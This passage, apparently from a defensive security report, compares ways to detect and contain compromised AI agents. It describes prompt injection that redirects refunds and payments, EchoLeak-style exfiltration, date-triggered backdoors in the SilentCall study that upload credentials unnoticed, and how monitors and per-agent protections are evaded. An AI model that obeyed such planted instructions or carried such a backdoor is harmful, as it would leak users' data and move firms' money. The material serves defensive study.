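| Stolen-token use | Often catch it, because the thief calls from a different machine | Often catch it, because thieves tend to explore and copy more than the agent does | Misses it, because the thief's calls don't pass through the agent program |
| Prompt injection | Miss it, because the agent calls from its usual server with its genuine credential | Catch it only if the attacker's goal needs an unusual resource, volume or order | Often catches it, because the user didn't ask for the action |
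| Control of the agent's machine | Mostly miss it, because the address and credential are right, though new client software may stand out | Catch it if the attacker's code behaves differently from the agent | Unreliable, because the attacker can bypass the reviewer or alter what it reads |
| Malicious tool or planted memory | Miss it, unless the tool's operator uses the agent's token from another server | Catch a change in behaviour, but may learn a tool that was malicious from the start as normal | Often catches it, unless the reviewer takes a planted note for the user's instruction |

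These judgements draw on separate tests and incidents, not one experiment. A firm could compare the customer database's log with the agent's own record to catch some of the stolen-token use that monitoring otherwise misses. A call that appears only in the database's log probably came from something other than the agent program.

Task comparison can also miss an attacker who makes the request directly. If an intruder logs in as Ana and asks for discounts, the assistant's search matches the request. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing an agent's actions with the purpose for which the firm deployed it. This method might stop the intruder from using the sales assistant to analyse salaries, but probably not from looking up discounts, which is part of the assistant's job.

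### Does a compromised agent's activity look normal?

The Hacker News article on the kill chain claims that when an attacker uses an agent's existing workflow, "everything looks normal". How far this is true depends mostly on what the attacker wants.

The claim is wrong for attacks that require unusual actions, such as the Drift thieves' bulk exports or a search of the payroll system by the sales assistant.

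Other attacks involve usual actions with unusual content. In EchoLeak, Copilot searched an employee's files and wrote an answer, as it normally does, but the answer included an image address containing confidential data. Zavrak found that in such cases a log of the full text reveals more than a log of tool names.

The claim is closest to the truth when the attacker's goal is entirely part of the agent's ordinary work. The Instagram takeovers are an example, since the assistant's job was to help people reset passwords. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon, introduces 90 test cases in which an attacker tampers with the task in progress instead of replacing it. In one, a user asks an agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and to take the refund amount from the order record, which authorises $899.99. The buyer's evidence puts it at $1,074.99.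 The agent has to read the evidence and issue a refund anyway, so the attacker only needs it to use the wrong amount.

Across five models, attacks of this kind succeeded 17.0% of the time without any defence. Progent, a system that checks each tool call against a policy, reduced this only to 15.4%. In an analysis of two of the models, checks on which tool the agent used blocked no malicious calls, and the few blocks came from checks on the inputs.

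The attacks were also harder to filter out when they used false claims instead of instructions. One defence looks for planted instructions and removes them before the agent reads them. It cut the success rate of direct instructions, such as one to issue a refund of $1,074.99, to 2.4%. False claims, such as one that $1,074.99 was the authorised total, still succeeded 12.1% of the time.

A monitor could catch the inflated refund by comparing it with the order record, because the user named that record as the authority. But if the user had asked only for the buyer's stated reason for wanting a refund, and the buyer had lied, the agent would be doing its job correctly by reporting the lie. Zhang and colleagues class this as misinformation, not prompt injection, and detecting it usually requires independent evidence.

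An attacker who knows an agent's normal profile may also be able to stay within it.

### A limit on every detector

These cases differ in how much the records of compromised and normal sessions overlap. This overlap limits how accurately any detector can tell them apart, however well trained it is.

Statisticians use the total variation distance to measure how much the records of compromised sessions differ from those of normal ones. For any set of possible records, such as all those with a discount search, they can compare the share of compromised sessions whose records are in the set with the share of normal sessions whose records are. The distance is the largest difference between these shares across all sets, which is essentially the definition in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024). It is 0 if the two kinds of session produce every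 record equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same record.

A detector picks out such a set, namely the records it flags. The difference between its true-positive and false-positive rates therefore can't exceed the largest difference possible:

true-positive rate − false-positive rate ≤ total variation distance

*On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples* (2022) uses the same inequality to limit what an attacker can learn about private data.

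With a distance of 0.1 and 1% false alarms, a detector can catch at most 11% of compromises. Suppose the log contains only tool names, and the sales assistant searches discounts in 1% of normal sessions and 11% of hijacked ones. If the sessions are otherwise alike, the distance is 0.1, and a detector that flags every discount search reaches this limit.

A detector can't always reach the limit. If the assistant searched discounts in 40% of normal sessions and 50% of hijacked ones, the distance would still be 0.1. To keep false alarms to 1%, the detector could flag only one in 40 of the sessions with a discount search, chosen at random, and would catch 1.25% of hijackings.

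Repeated attacks are easier to detect because small differences add up. Over *N* independent sessions, the distance can grow up to *N*-fold, though it can never exceed 1. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026), a paper on recognising AI-written text, cites a result that reliable detection needs on the order of 1/distance² samples, or roughly a hundred for a distance of 0.1. A thief who uses a stolen key for weeks may well provide that many sessions, unlike an email that hijacks the assistant once.

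### What a detector gains by observing more

The distance depends on what the detector observes, so a firm can raise the limit by recording more. An extra field in the log may distinguish two sessions that used to look identical. Adding a field can't lower the limit, because the detector can ignore it.

Recording where an instruction came from is especially useful. Suppose the firm traces what prompted each tool call and finds that a customer's email prompted at least one call in 90% of hijacked sessions but only 2% of normal ones. If the firm flags those sessions, the two rates differ by 88 percentage points, so the distance is at least 0.88, even though the tool calls haven't changed. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace agents' actions, treats prompt injection as a tracing problem in which the key question is whether malicious content influenced a later action.

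*Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes a detector that uses such information. It compares an agent's actions with patterns from past runs and sends doubtful cases to a language model. This model receives the user's request, the proposed tool call, and the source of each input with an excerpt from that source. A review, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), reports that the system stopped 94.3% of successful injections on two benchmarks and allowed 95.1% of normal runs, which implies a distance of at least 0.89 on those benchmarks. But the recorded origins can be wrong. Agent-Sentry's prompt for the reviewing model includes a warning that agents sometimes follow an instruction they have read but attribute the value to the user.

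Copty and colleagues measured how much context helps on more than 10,000 recorded runs from AgentDojo. A monitor that saw only the user's request and the run had an AUROC of 0.843. Adding the agent's configuration raised this to 0.897. Replacing the configuration with a structured profile of the agent's purpose and limits raised it to 0.949, compared with 0.909 for AlignmentCheck. At a fixed threshold, however, 76% of the alerts from the monitor with the profile were correct, compared with 96% of AlignmentCheck's.

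If the profile mostly reorganised what was already in the configuration, the gain from 0.897 to 0.949 must have come from better use of the same information, not from a higher limit. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026) reports a similar weakness in programs that AI agents had written with built-in checks for failure. The researchers caused the failures by changing the programs' surroundings, without any attacker. In four of five settings, the checks missed at least half of the failures. Adding checks on 32 randomly chosen relations in the programs' records removed most of the misses. A firm with poor detection may therefore already have the evidence it needs in its logs.

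### When identity works better than behaviour

In *Detecting Shadow AI* (November 2026), Canale and Soulis looked for agents that employees run on Windows laptops without approval. Such an agent often keeps an encrypted connection to a model provider and runs commands between messages. An ordinary automation script can do the same with another service.

Canale and Soulis call such a pair behavioural twins. A detector that uses only behaviour has to treat them alike, so it either misses the agent or wrongly flags the script. The distance between their records is zero unless the detector also observes which service each one connects to.

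The researchers ran 12 synthetic agents and nine harmless workloads five times each. Three of the harmless workloads ran agent scripts against services with no language model, such as a catalogue of software packages. Two behavioural rules were designed to flag any program with an encrypted connection that also started a command shell. Both rules flagged all three of these workloads and a routine software installation. The researchers' detector combines behaviour with the identity of the remote service and other traces of AI software. It flagged none of the nine harmless workloads and detected each agent in at least three of its five runs.

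Canale and Soulis acknowledge that the comparison favours their detector. They corrected two of its rules after seeing results from the same tests, and the behavioural rules they compared it with were simple. A better behavioural rule might recognise the rhythm of a model's replies as they arrive. Their detector, which checks identity, also missed an agent that reached its model through an unknown relay server, while both behavioural rules flagged it.

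These agents were unapproved, not compromised, so the study doesn't measure attacks. But the same argument applies to a stolen token. If a thief makes the same searches as the sales assistant, the thief's network address or software may be the only sign of the theft.

### Backdoors that wait in the model

An agent can also be compromised long before its behaviour changes. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) took open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and trained them to behave normally until the system date reached 2026, then to upload the user's credentials while doing the requested work. With the date set to 2026, the models made the malicious call on at least 99.6% of requests, and in the main test their replies never mentioned it. They scored about the same on standard benchmarks as models given the same training without the backdoor.

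While such a backdoor is dormant, the agent acts almost exactly like an agent without one, so comparing its activity with a baseline or with its assigned task reveals nothing. Identity checks don't help either, because the firm installed the model itself.

A monitor can detect the upload once it happens. A small classifier that read each tool call separately caught every upload but also flagged 16.35% of legitimate calls. Pallakonda and colleagues then had a language model read the conversation and decide whether the user's request justified the most suspicious calls. This cut the false alarm rate to 1.73% and still caught every upload. But every attack used the same upload command, so the detection rate may not hold for other attacks.

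Chu (2026) argues in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that a control at one layer of an agent can't detect an attack confined to another. This is compatible with the SilentCall result because that attack wasn't confined to the model. To steal anything, it had to make a tool call, which the monitor could see.

Finding a backdoor before it activates requires probing the model. When the researchers made the models' output much more random than usual, the poisoned models attempted the upload in about 2% to 4% of ordinary requests, while the clean ones never did. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes another method, which found phrases close to the secret trigger in an older backdoored model without setting off the backdoor.

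### How quickly alarms come, and what false ones cost

Identity checks can be very fast, because a server can run them before it answers, as Salesforce did with Okta's address list, but their speed depends on where they run. Canale and Soulis designed their laptop detector to scan once an hour. When they tested it with scans at random moments, 15 of 40 scans detected an agent that connected only intermittently.

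Monitoring against a baseline often can't recognise an attack until the agent has taken several actions. *AI Agent Threat Response* (McDaniel, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that reads a configuration file, extracts a credential and sends a web request. Each step can be legitimate, and the agent may already have used the credential by the time the sequence looks dangerous. McDaniel works for GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding exposed credentials in advance, but the concern is reasonable because the main export at Cloudflare took little more than three minutes.

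Task comparison can run before each action, but it adds some delay. In the SilentCall tests, the small classifier took about 4 milliseconds per call, while the version with a second model averaged 520 milliseconds. With the second model, an agent that makes 100 calls would take almost a minute longer, which matters little for a task that runs overnight but would annoy a user who is waiting.

The effect of a false alarm depends on what the firm does with it. If a supplier moves an agent to a new server, an address list may block the agent completely, but an engineer can quickly find the cause and correct the list. A false alert from a baseline takes up an analyst's time, and there would probably be many, given the measured precision of current detectors.

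Legitimate changes are likely to cause many false alarms. In the arcade game Seaquest, one of the settings that Cao and colleagues tested, a monitor built from records of normal runs missed only 5% of failures and rarely raised an alarm when nothing had changed. But when the game had changed and the program playing it still worked, the monitor raised an alarm in 69% of cases. A firm that gives its agent new tools could have the same problem.

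If the firm blocks suspicious actions automatically, it loses some legitimate work. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, when there was no attack, agents completed 95.3% of tasks without any defence and 78.9% with ARGUS, a system that allows consequential actions only if the request or apparently trustworthy evidence supports them. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 17.0% to 9.8%. At those rates, the firm would lose about one task in six to prevent fewer than half of the successful attacks. That might be acceptable for an agent that issues refunds, if staff can complete blocked refunds by hand, but it would not be worthwhile for an assistant whose drafts Ana reads before she sends them.

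## What limits the damage when nobody notices the compromise?

A firm can limit what an attacker gets from an agent without knowing that there is an attacker. If the sales assistant's token doesn't open the discount table, a planted email can't get discounts out of it, even if nobody reads the alerts. Measures of this kind differ in which routes they constrain:

| Measure | Stolen token | Prompt injection | Control of the agent's machine |
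|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions cut to the task | Limit what the thief can open | Limit what the agent can do for the attacker | Same limit, unless the machine holds other credentials |
| Short-lived tokens | Lock the thief out at expiry, unless the thief can renew them | Little effect, because the agent keeps getting new ones | Little effect, because the attacker can request new ones |
| Separate identity per agent or task | The thief gets one agent's access | The attacker gets one agent's access | Same, unless several agents share the machine |
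| Credential broker | Leaves few lasting keys to steal | Keeps keys away from the model, but the agent can still request access | The attacker can make requests as the agent but can't copy the stored keys |
| Approval of irreversible actions | Works only if the broker or the target system requires it | Works if the approver notices the attack | Works only if the check runs on another machine |
| Fast revocation | Ends the access once someone orders it | Same | Same |

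A malicious tool that steers the agent can be treated as prompt injection, and one whose operator copies a token can be treated as token theft. Planted memory also works like prompt injection, but cancelling a token doesn't remove the memory.

### Smaller and shorter-lived access

In its August 2026 post, NIST points to Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that allows more detailed permissions than an ordinary scope. The firm could use it to specify the city and dates for Ana's request. Another specification, Transaction Tokens, is meant to carry such limits from one agent to the next, so that authority shrinks down the chain.

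The firm should set these limits before the agent reads anything an outsider wrote. If the agent can obtain wider permissions during a task, so can an attacker who has hijacked it.

Short-lived access tokens mainly help against slow thieves. A copied token that lasted an hour would have expired long before the Drift thieves ran their first broad query at Cloudflare, unless they could renew it. They may have been able to, since they had been inside Drift's cloud environment. The ARTEX attack was much faster, and an hour would have been long enough for it.

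An agent is easier to cut off if it has its own identity. If 300 employees use an agent through one shared key, cancelling the key stops everyone's work, so staff may hesitate to cancel it. An identity created for a single task can expire when the task ends. NIST observes that firms often run short-lived agents without realising that the credentials should be equally short-lived.

### Keeping credentials in a broker

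Hartman, in *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy*, proposes a broker that holds an agent's lasting credentials for it. In Hartman's example, an agent monitors cloud servers, queries a database, opens support tickets and sends chat messages. To read the servers' performance figures, it would go through these steps:

1. The agent proves its identity with a certificate tied to the environment in which it runs, and describes the access it needs.
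2. One part of the broker, which holds no credentials, compares the request with the firm's policy and the agent's usual behaviour.
3. If the request passes, a separate part issues a token that only allows reading performance figures and expires after 60 seconds. The token is also bound to the agent's own key.
4. To query the database, the agent has to make another request.

Hartman argues that an attacker who compromises the agent at this point has one token and can't move on to the other services. This is convincing for an attacker who has copied the token. But a hijacked agent can request database access from the broker as usual, and the broker will probably grant it if such queries are routine. The broker's policy therefore limits a hijacked agent much more than the 60 seconds do.

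The broker is also an attractive target because it keeps lasting credentials in one place. Hartman cites the March 2026 compromise of LiteLLM, a gateway that holds firms' keys for many AI services, as a warning against this practice. Splitting the broker in two prevents an intruder in the policy part from getting credentials, but an intruder with full control of the other part would presumably already have them. The design is an early proposal, and Hartman gives no test results.

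### Approval and revocation

Hartman's broker approves low-risk requests automatically. For moderate ones, it notifies a person and waits for their answer. Destructive or administrative actions require live approval with a second login factor. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) suggest similar tiers, with emails to outsiders and bank transfers in the strictest.

If only the agent program requires approval for payments, a thief with the agent's token can skip that step by calling the payment system directly. The approver also needs to see the real recipient and amount, because a hijacked model could write a misleading description of the payment.

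Someone has to notice a problem before anyone can revoke access, but it does not have to be the victim. In the Drift thefts, Salesloft cut off the stolen connection before Cloudflare suspected anything, although this was too late to prevent the main export.

A cancelled token will keep working until it expires if the customer database verifies tokens itself without checking with the authorisation server. Short lifetimes therefore make revocation take effect sooner. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), a digest of responses to a separate NIST inquiry, lists Okta, Cloudflare and the OpenID Foundation among supporters of agent identities with limited permissions and "machine-speed revocation". Hartman would plant fake credentials near the real ones and trigger revocation automatically when an agent uses one, since a legitimate agent has no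 reason to.

### A planted instruction that can't move money

None of these measures stops a hijacked agent from misusing access its task requires. An agent that pays suppliers, for example, needs permission to make payments. Two designs from 2025 address this problem by tracking where instructions and data come from. Both build on Simon Willison's idea of two models, one that plans the work without seeing untrusted text and another that reads untrusted text but has no tools.

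Suppose Ben, who works in accounts at Ana's firm, asks an agent to pay the supplier Dupont the €1,200 it is owed and to summarise Dupont's latest email. An attacker has planted an instruction in that email to transfer €9,000 to another account.

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented the first design, CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). On the description by Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, it would handle Ben's request as follows:

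1. A privileged model receives Ben's request, but not the email, and writes a short program:

```
email = latest_email("Dupont")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise this email", email)
send_money("Dupont", 1200)
show(summary)
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and stores it under the name "email".
3. The quarantined model reads the email, including the planted instruction. It may even obey and write "transfer €9,000", but it has no tools, so those words only end up in the summary.
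4. The interpreter makes the one payment in the program. Nothing in the email can add another.

A fixed program is not enough if Ben asks the agent to pay whatever amount the email gives. The quarantined model then has to supply the amount, and the attacker can change it without changing the program. CaMeL therefore attaches tags to every value, which it calls capabilities. They record where the value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a rule for that tool. For payments, the rule could be:

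send_money ⇒ not (recipient tainted or amount tainted)

A value is "tainted" if it derives from an untrusted source. Under this rule, the interpreter would block payment of an amount taken from the email, whether or not the email was malicious.

The successor by Nikolaou and colleagues checks such rules before the program runs. It translates the program into a diagram of every path it could take, and a standard verification tool searches for a path that breaks a rule. If it finds one, the privileged model gets a description of the problem and can repair the program before the agent calls any tool. The method can also check rules about order, such as one requiring approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. Because it simplifies loops, it may reject some safe programs.

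### Labels that follow the data

Microsoft's FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe, lets the model choose one step at a time instead of writing the whole program in advance. Every piece of data has a label that specifies whether it is trusted and who may read it. Anything derived from several pieces gets the stricter combination:

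trusted combined with untrusted = untrusted

{Ana, Ben, Chloe} combined with {Ben, Chloe, David} = {Ben, Chloe}

A summary of two documents with those readers could therefore go only to Ben and Chloe. If the sales assistant could send email, a rule based on readers could stop it from sending other customers' discounts to the customer in Lyon.

When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES hides it in a variable. The planning model sees the variable's name and can pass it to another tool or to a quarantined model. It can also open the variable, but this makes its whole context untrusted. With a rule that allows payments only from a trusted context, Ben's request could go three ways:

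| Has the planning model opened the email? | Payment it requests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No | €1,200 to Dupont | Paid |
| Yes | €9,000 to the attacker | Refused |
| Yes | €1,200 to Dupont | Refused |

In the second case, the model follows the planted instruction, but the money still doesn't move. The third case shows the drawback of this protection. FIDES can't determine whether the email influenced a request, so it also blocks the payment that Ben wanted.

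FIDES can reduce this drawback by letting the planning model query the quarantined model for a yes-or-no answer about the email. A policy can then allow further actions. A single yes or no can't carry a planted instruction, although the attacker may still be able to choose the answer.

Neither design protects Ben from a misleading summary. If the summary lists a new bank account for Dupont, he may change the details himself. Both designs also assume that the user and the tools can be trusted, so they don't protect against stolen tokens or dishonest tool suppliers. They would not have detected the attackers in the Instagram takeovers, because those attackers were the assistant's users.

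Information can also leak indirectly. In Tallam and Miller's example, a program repeats a harmless web request a secret number of times, so anyone who counts the requests learns the number. FIDES guarantees only that data doesn't flow directly to the wrong place, because Costa and colleagues consider a complete ban on indirect flows too restrictive. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves a stronger property for a formal model that covers CaMeL-style agents, namely that changes to untrusted data can't influence any value the system treats as trusted.

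### What the protection costs in tests

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, which has 97 ordinary tasks. Planted instructions succeeded 152 times against a basic agent and 21 times against FIDES with its rules switched off. With the rules on, none succeeded against either agent. The benchmark's automatic scoring counted three successes against FIDES, but the researchers inspected them and concluded that they weren't real attacks.

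The rules therefore provided the security, while the hidden variables mostly helped the agent get work done despite the rules. These are the shares of tasks completed with GPT-4o when there was no attack:

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack (workplace chat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no rules | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic, with rules | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with rules | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

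The perfect security score calls for some caution because the researchers marked a data field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A firm doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use, so it would have to either distrust more fields, and have its agent complete fewer tasks, or risk trusting a field that an attacker uses.

Tallam and Miller give CaMeL a completion rate of 67% on the same benchmark. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, tested an adapted version of CaMeL. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks (30%), compared with 59 for SecureClaw. The gap between CaMeL's two completion rates suggests that the number of tasks it can complete depends heavily on the set-up, whereas the security result has been more consistent.

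Better models can complete more tasks under FIDES's restrictions. When Costa and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with OpenAI's reasoning model o1, the share of travel tasks completed rose from 41% to 68%. Both models are now old, so current ones would probably fail fewer tasks because of the restrictions.

### When protected agents call each other

Protecting each agent separately can still leave a gap between them. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A coordinating agent had to get information about job applicants from a database agent and have a notification agent send a summary to a colleague. The researchers planted in the database an instruction to email the information to an outside address.

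The database agent and the coordinator followed their programs correctly. But the coordinator put the summary, including the planted instruction, into the sentence it sent to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole sentence as a trusted request from its user, and its privileged model added the email to its program.

The researchers' solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data through separate channels, so the receiving agent's privileged model sees only the instructions. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected separately and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Although separate protection stopped nearly all of these attacks, an attacker who knows about the gap could target it. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks, but the loss was modest for the strongest models.

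### Can a firm work within these limits?

Least privilege seems to require a list of the agent's actions, but agents are useful partly because nobody has to write one. CaMeL has the model write the list for each task, before the model reads any untrusted data. This works for Ben's payment but fails if he asks the agent to follow whatever instructions are in Dupont's email. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) acknowledges that the two-model approach can't solve tasks whose steps are specified in untrusted data.

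How much this matters depends on the task. Costa and colleagues classified the AgentDojo tasks by whether the agent has to see the data before it can choose its actions. It has to in 5% of the office tasks and 10% of the travel tasks, but in 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks. Many of the banking tasks involve reading a file and following its instructions, which is what an attacker would want an agent to do.

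A person can approve the actions in such cases, but approvals easily become routine. NIST compares this to an attack in which the attacker keeps sending someone login prompts until they accept one. Anthropic's study supports this concern, since most testers approved a clearly dangerous command.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, respond by reducing the number of approvals. Their agent, Prudentia, is a successor to FIDES that takes the rules into account when planning, to avoid breaking them. It can also ask the user to endorse a document once instead of approving each action that follows. If an email contains ten jobs, the user answers one question instead of ten. But if the email also hides an eleventh job, a user who endorses the email approves that job too.

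With OpenAI's o3-mini, a basic agent that had to ask before every consequential action needed about 48 approvals across the AgentDojo tasks it completed. FIDES needed 19, and Prudentia about 17. With the newer o4-mini, FIDES needed 37 and Prudentia 19. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that people would reject every harmful request, so they did not test how well a tired user would respond.

The same study challenges the usual way of measuring lost usefulness, which compares a protected agent that works alone with an unprotected one that acts freely. But many real agents have to stop and ask for approval. If nobody is available to approve anything, the basic agent with o3-mini completes only 24.3% of tasks, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 59.1% for Prudentia. This answers the concern about lost usefulness for firms that already require approvals, but a firm that lets its agents act freely would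 still notice the loss.

Less ambitious controls may reduce performance less. Muruaga, who enforces limits on delegated authority outside the model, reports a loss of 8.6 percentage points in interactive tasks. For Ana's assistant, which reads contracts and writes drafts, narrow permissions and no ability to send mail are probably enough. Stricter designs make more sense for an agent that moves money, because it is harder for the firm to reverse a payment than to revoke a token.

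### NIST's questions and what followed

Much of this was still unsettled in February 2026, when Booth and colleagues asked in a NIST concept paper whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only for a task, and whether it should be tied to particular hardware or software. They also asked how firms should issue, update and revoke an agent's keys, and whether permissions can change while the agent works. Another question was how to handle answers compiled from many sources, since a user with the right to read each document might not have the right to read the combined result.

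The paper raises the questions of how to prevent prompt injection and how to minimise its impact afterwards. It also proposes tracking the origin of prompts and data to inform decisions about an agent's actions, as CaMeL and FIDES do. The project would start with agents inside companies and leave outside agents from untrusted sources for later.

The comment period ended on 2 April, and the paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to the conference programme for *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a talk by one of the paper's authors. NIST's cybersecurity centre has released a summary of the comments and now accepts feedback continuously, according to the NCCoE project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

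NIST's post of 27 August draws on those comments. Most of its advice is established practice, such as giving agents their own credentials and short-lived tokens with limited scope. It also warns that even an agent with strictly limited permissions may find forgotten credentials or exploit a weakness to get more. It mentions "flight plans", in which a person approves a planned series of actions together, as a way to reduce the number of approvals. The post doesn't directly answer the question about damage after an injection, although narrower access would reduce that damage.

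In September, NIST (2026) finalised separate guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. According to *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026), they cover how federal agencies and cloud providers should issue, verify and revoke tokens. A second post on agents, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed on 27 October. The demonstration project, which is meant to produce a practical guide with working examples, was still being planned in November.
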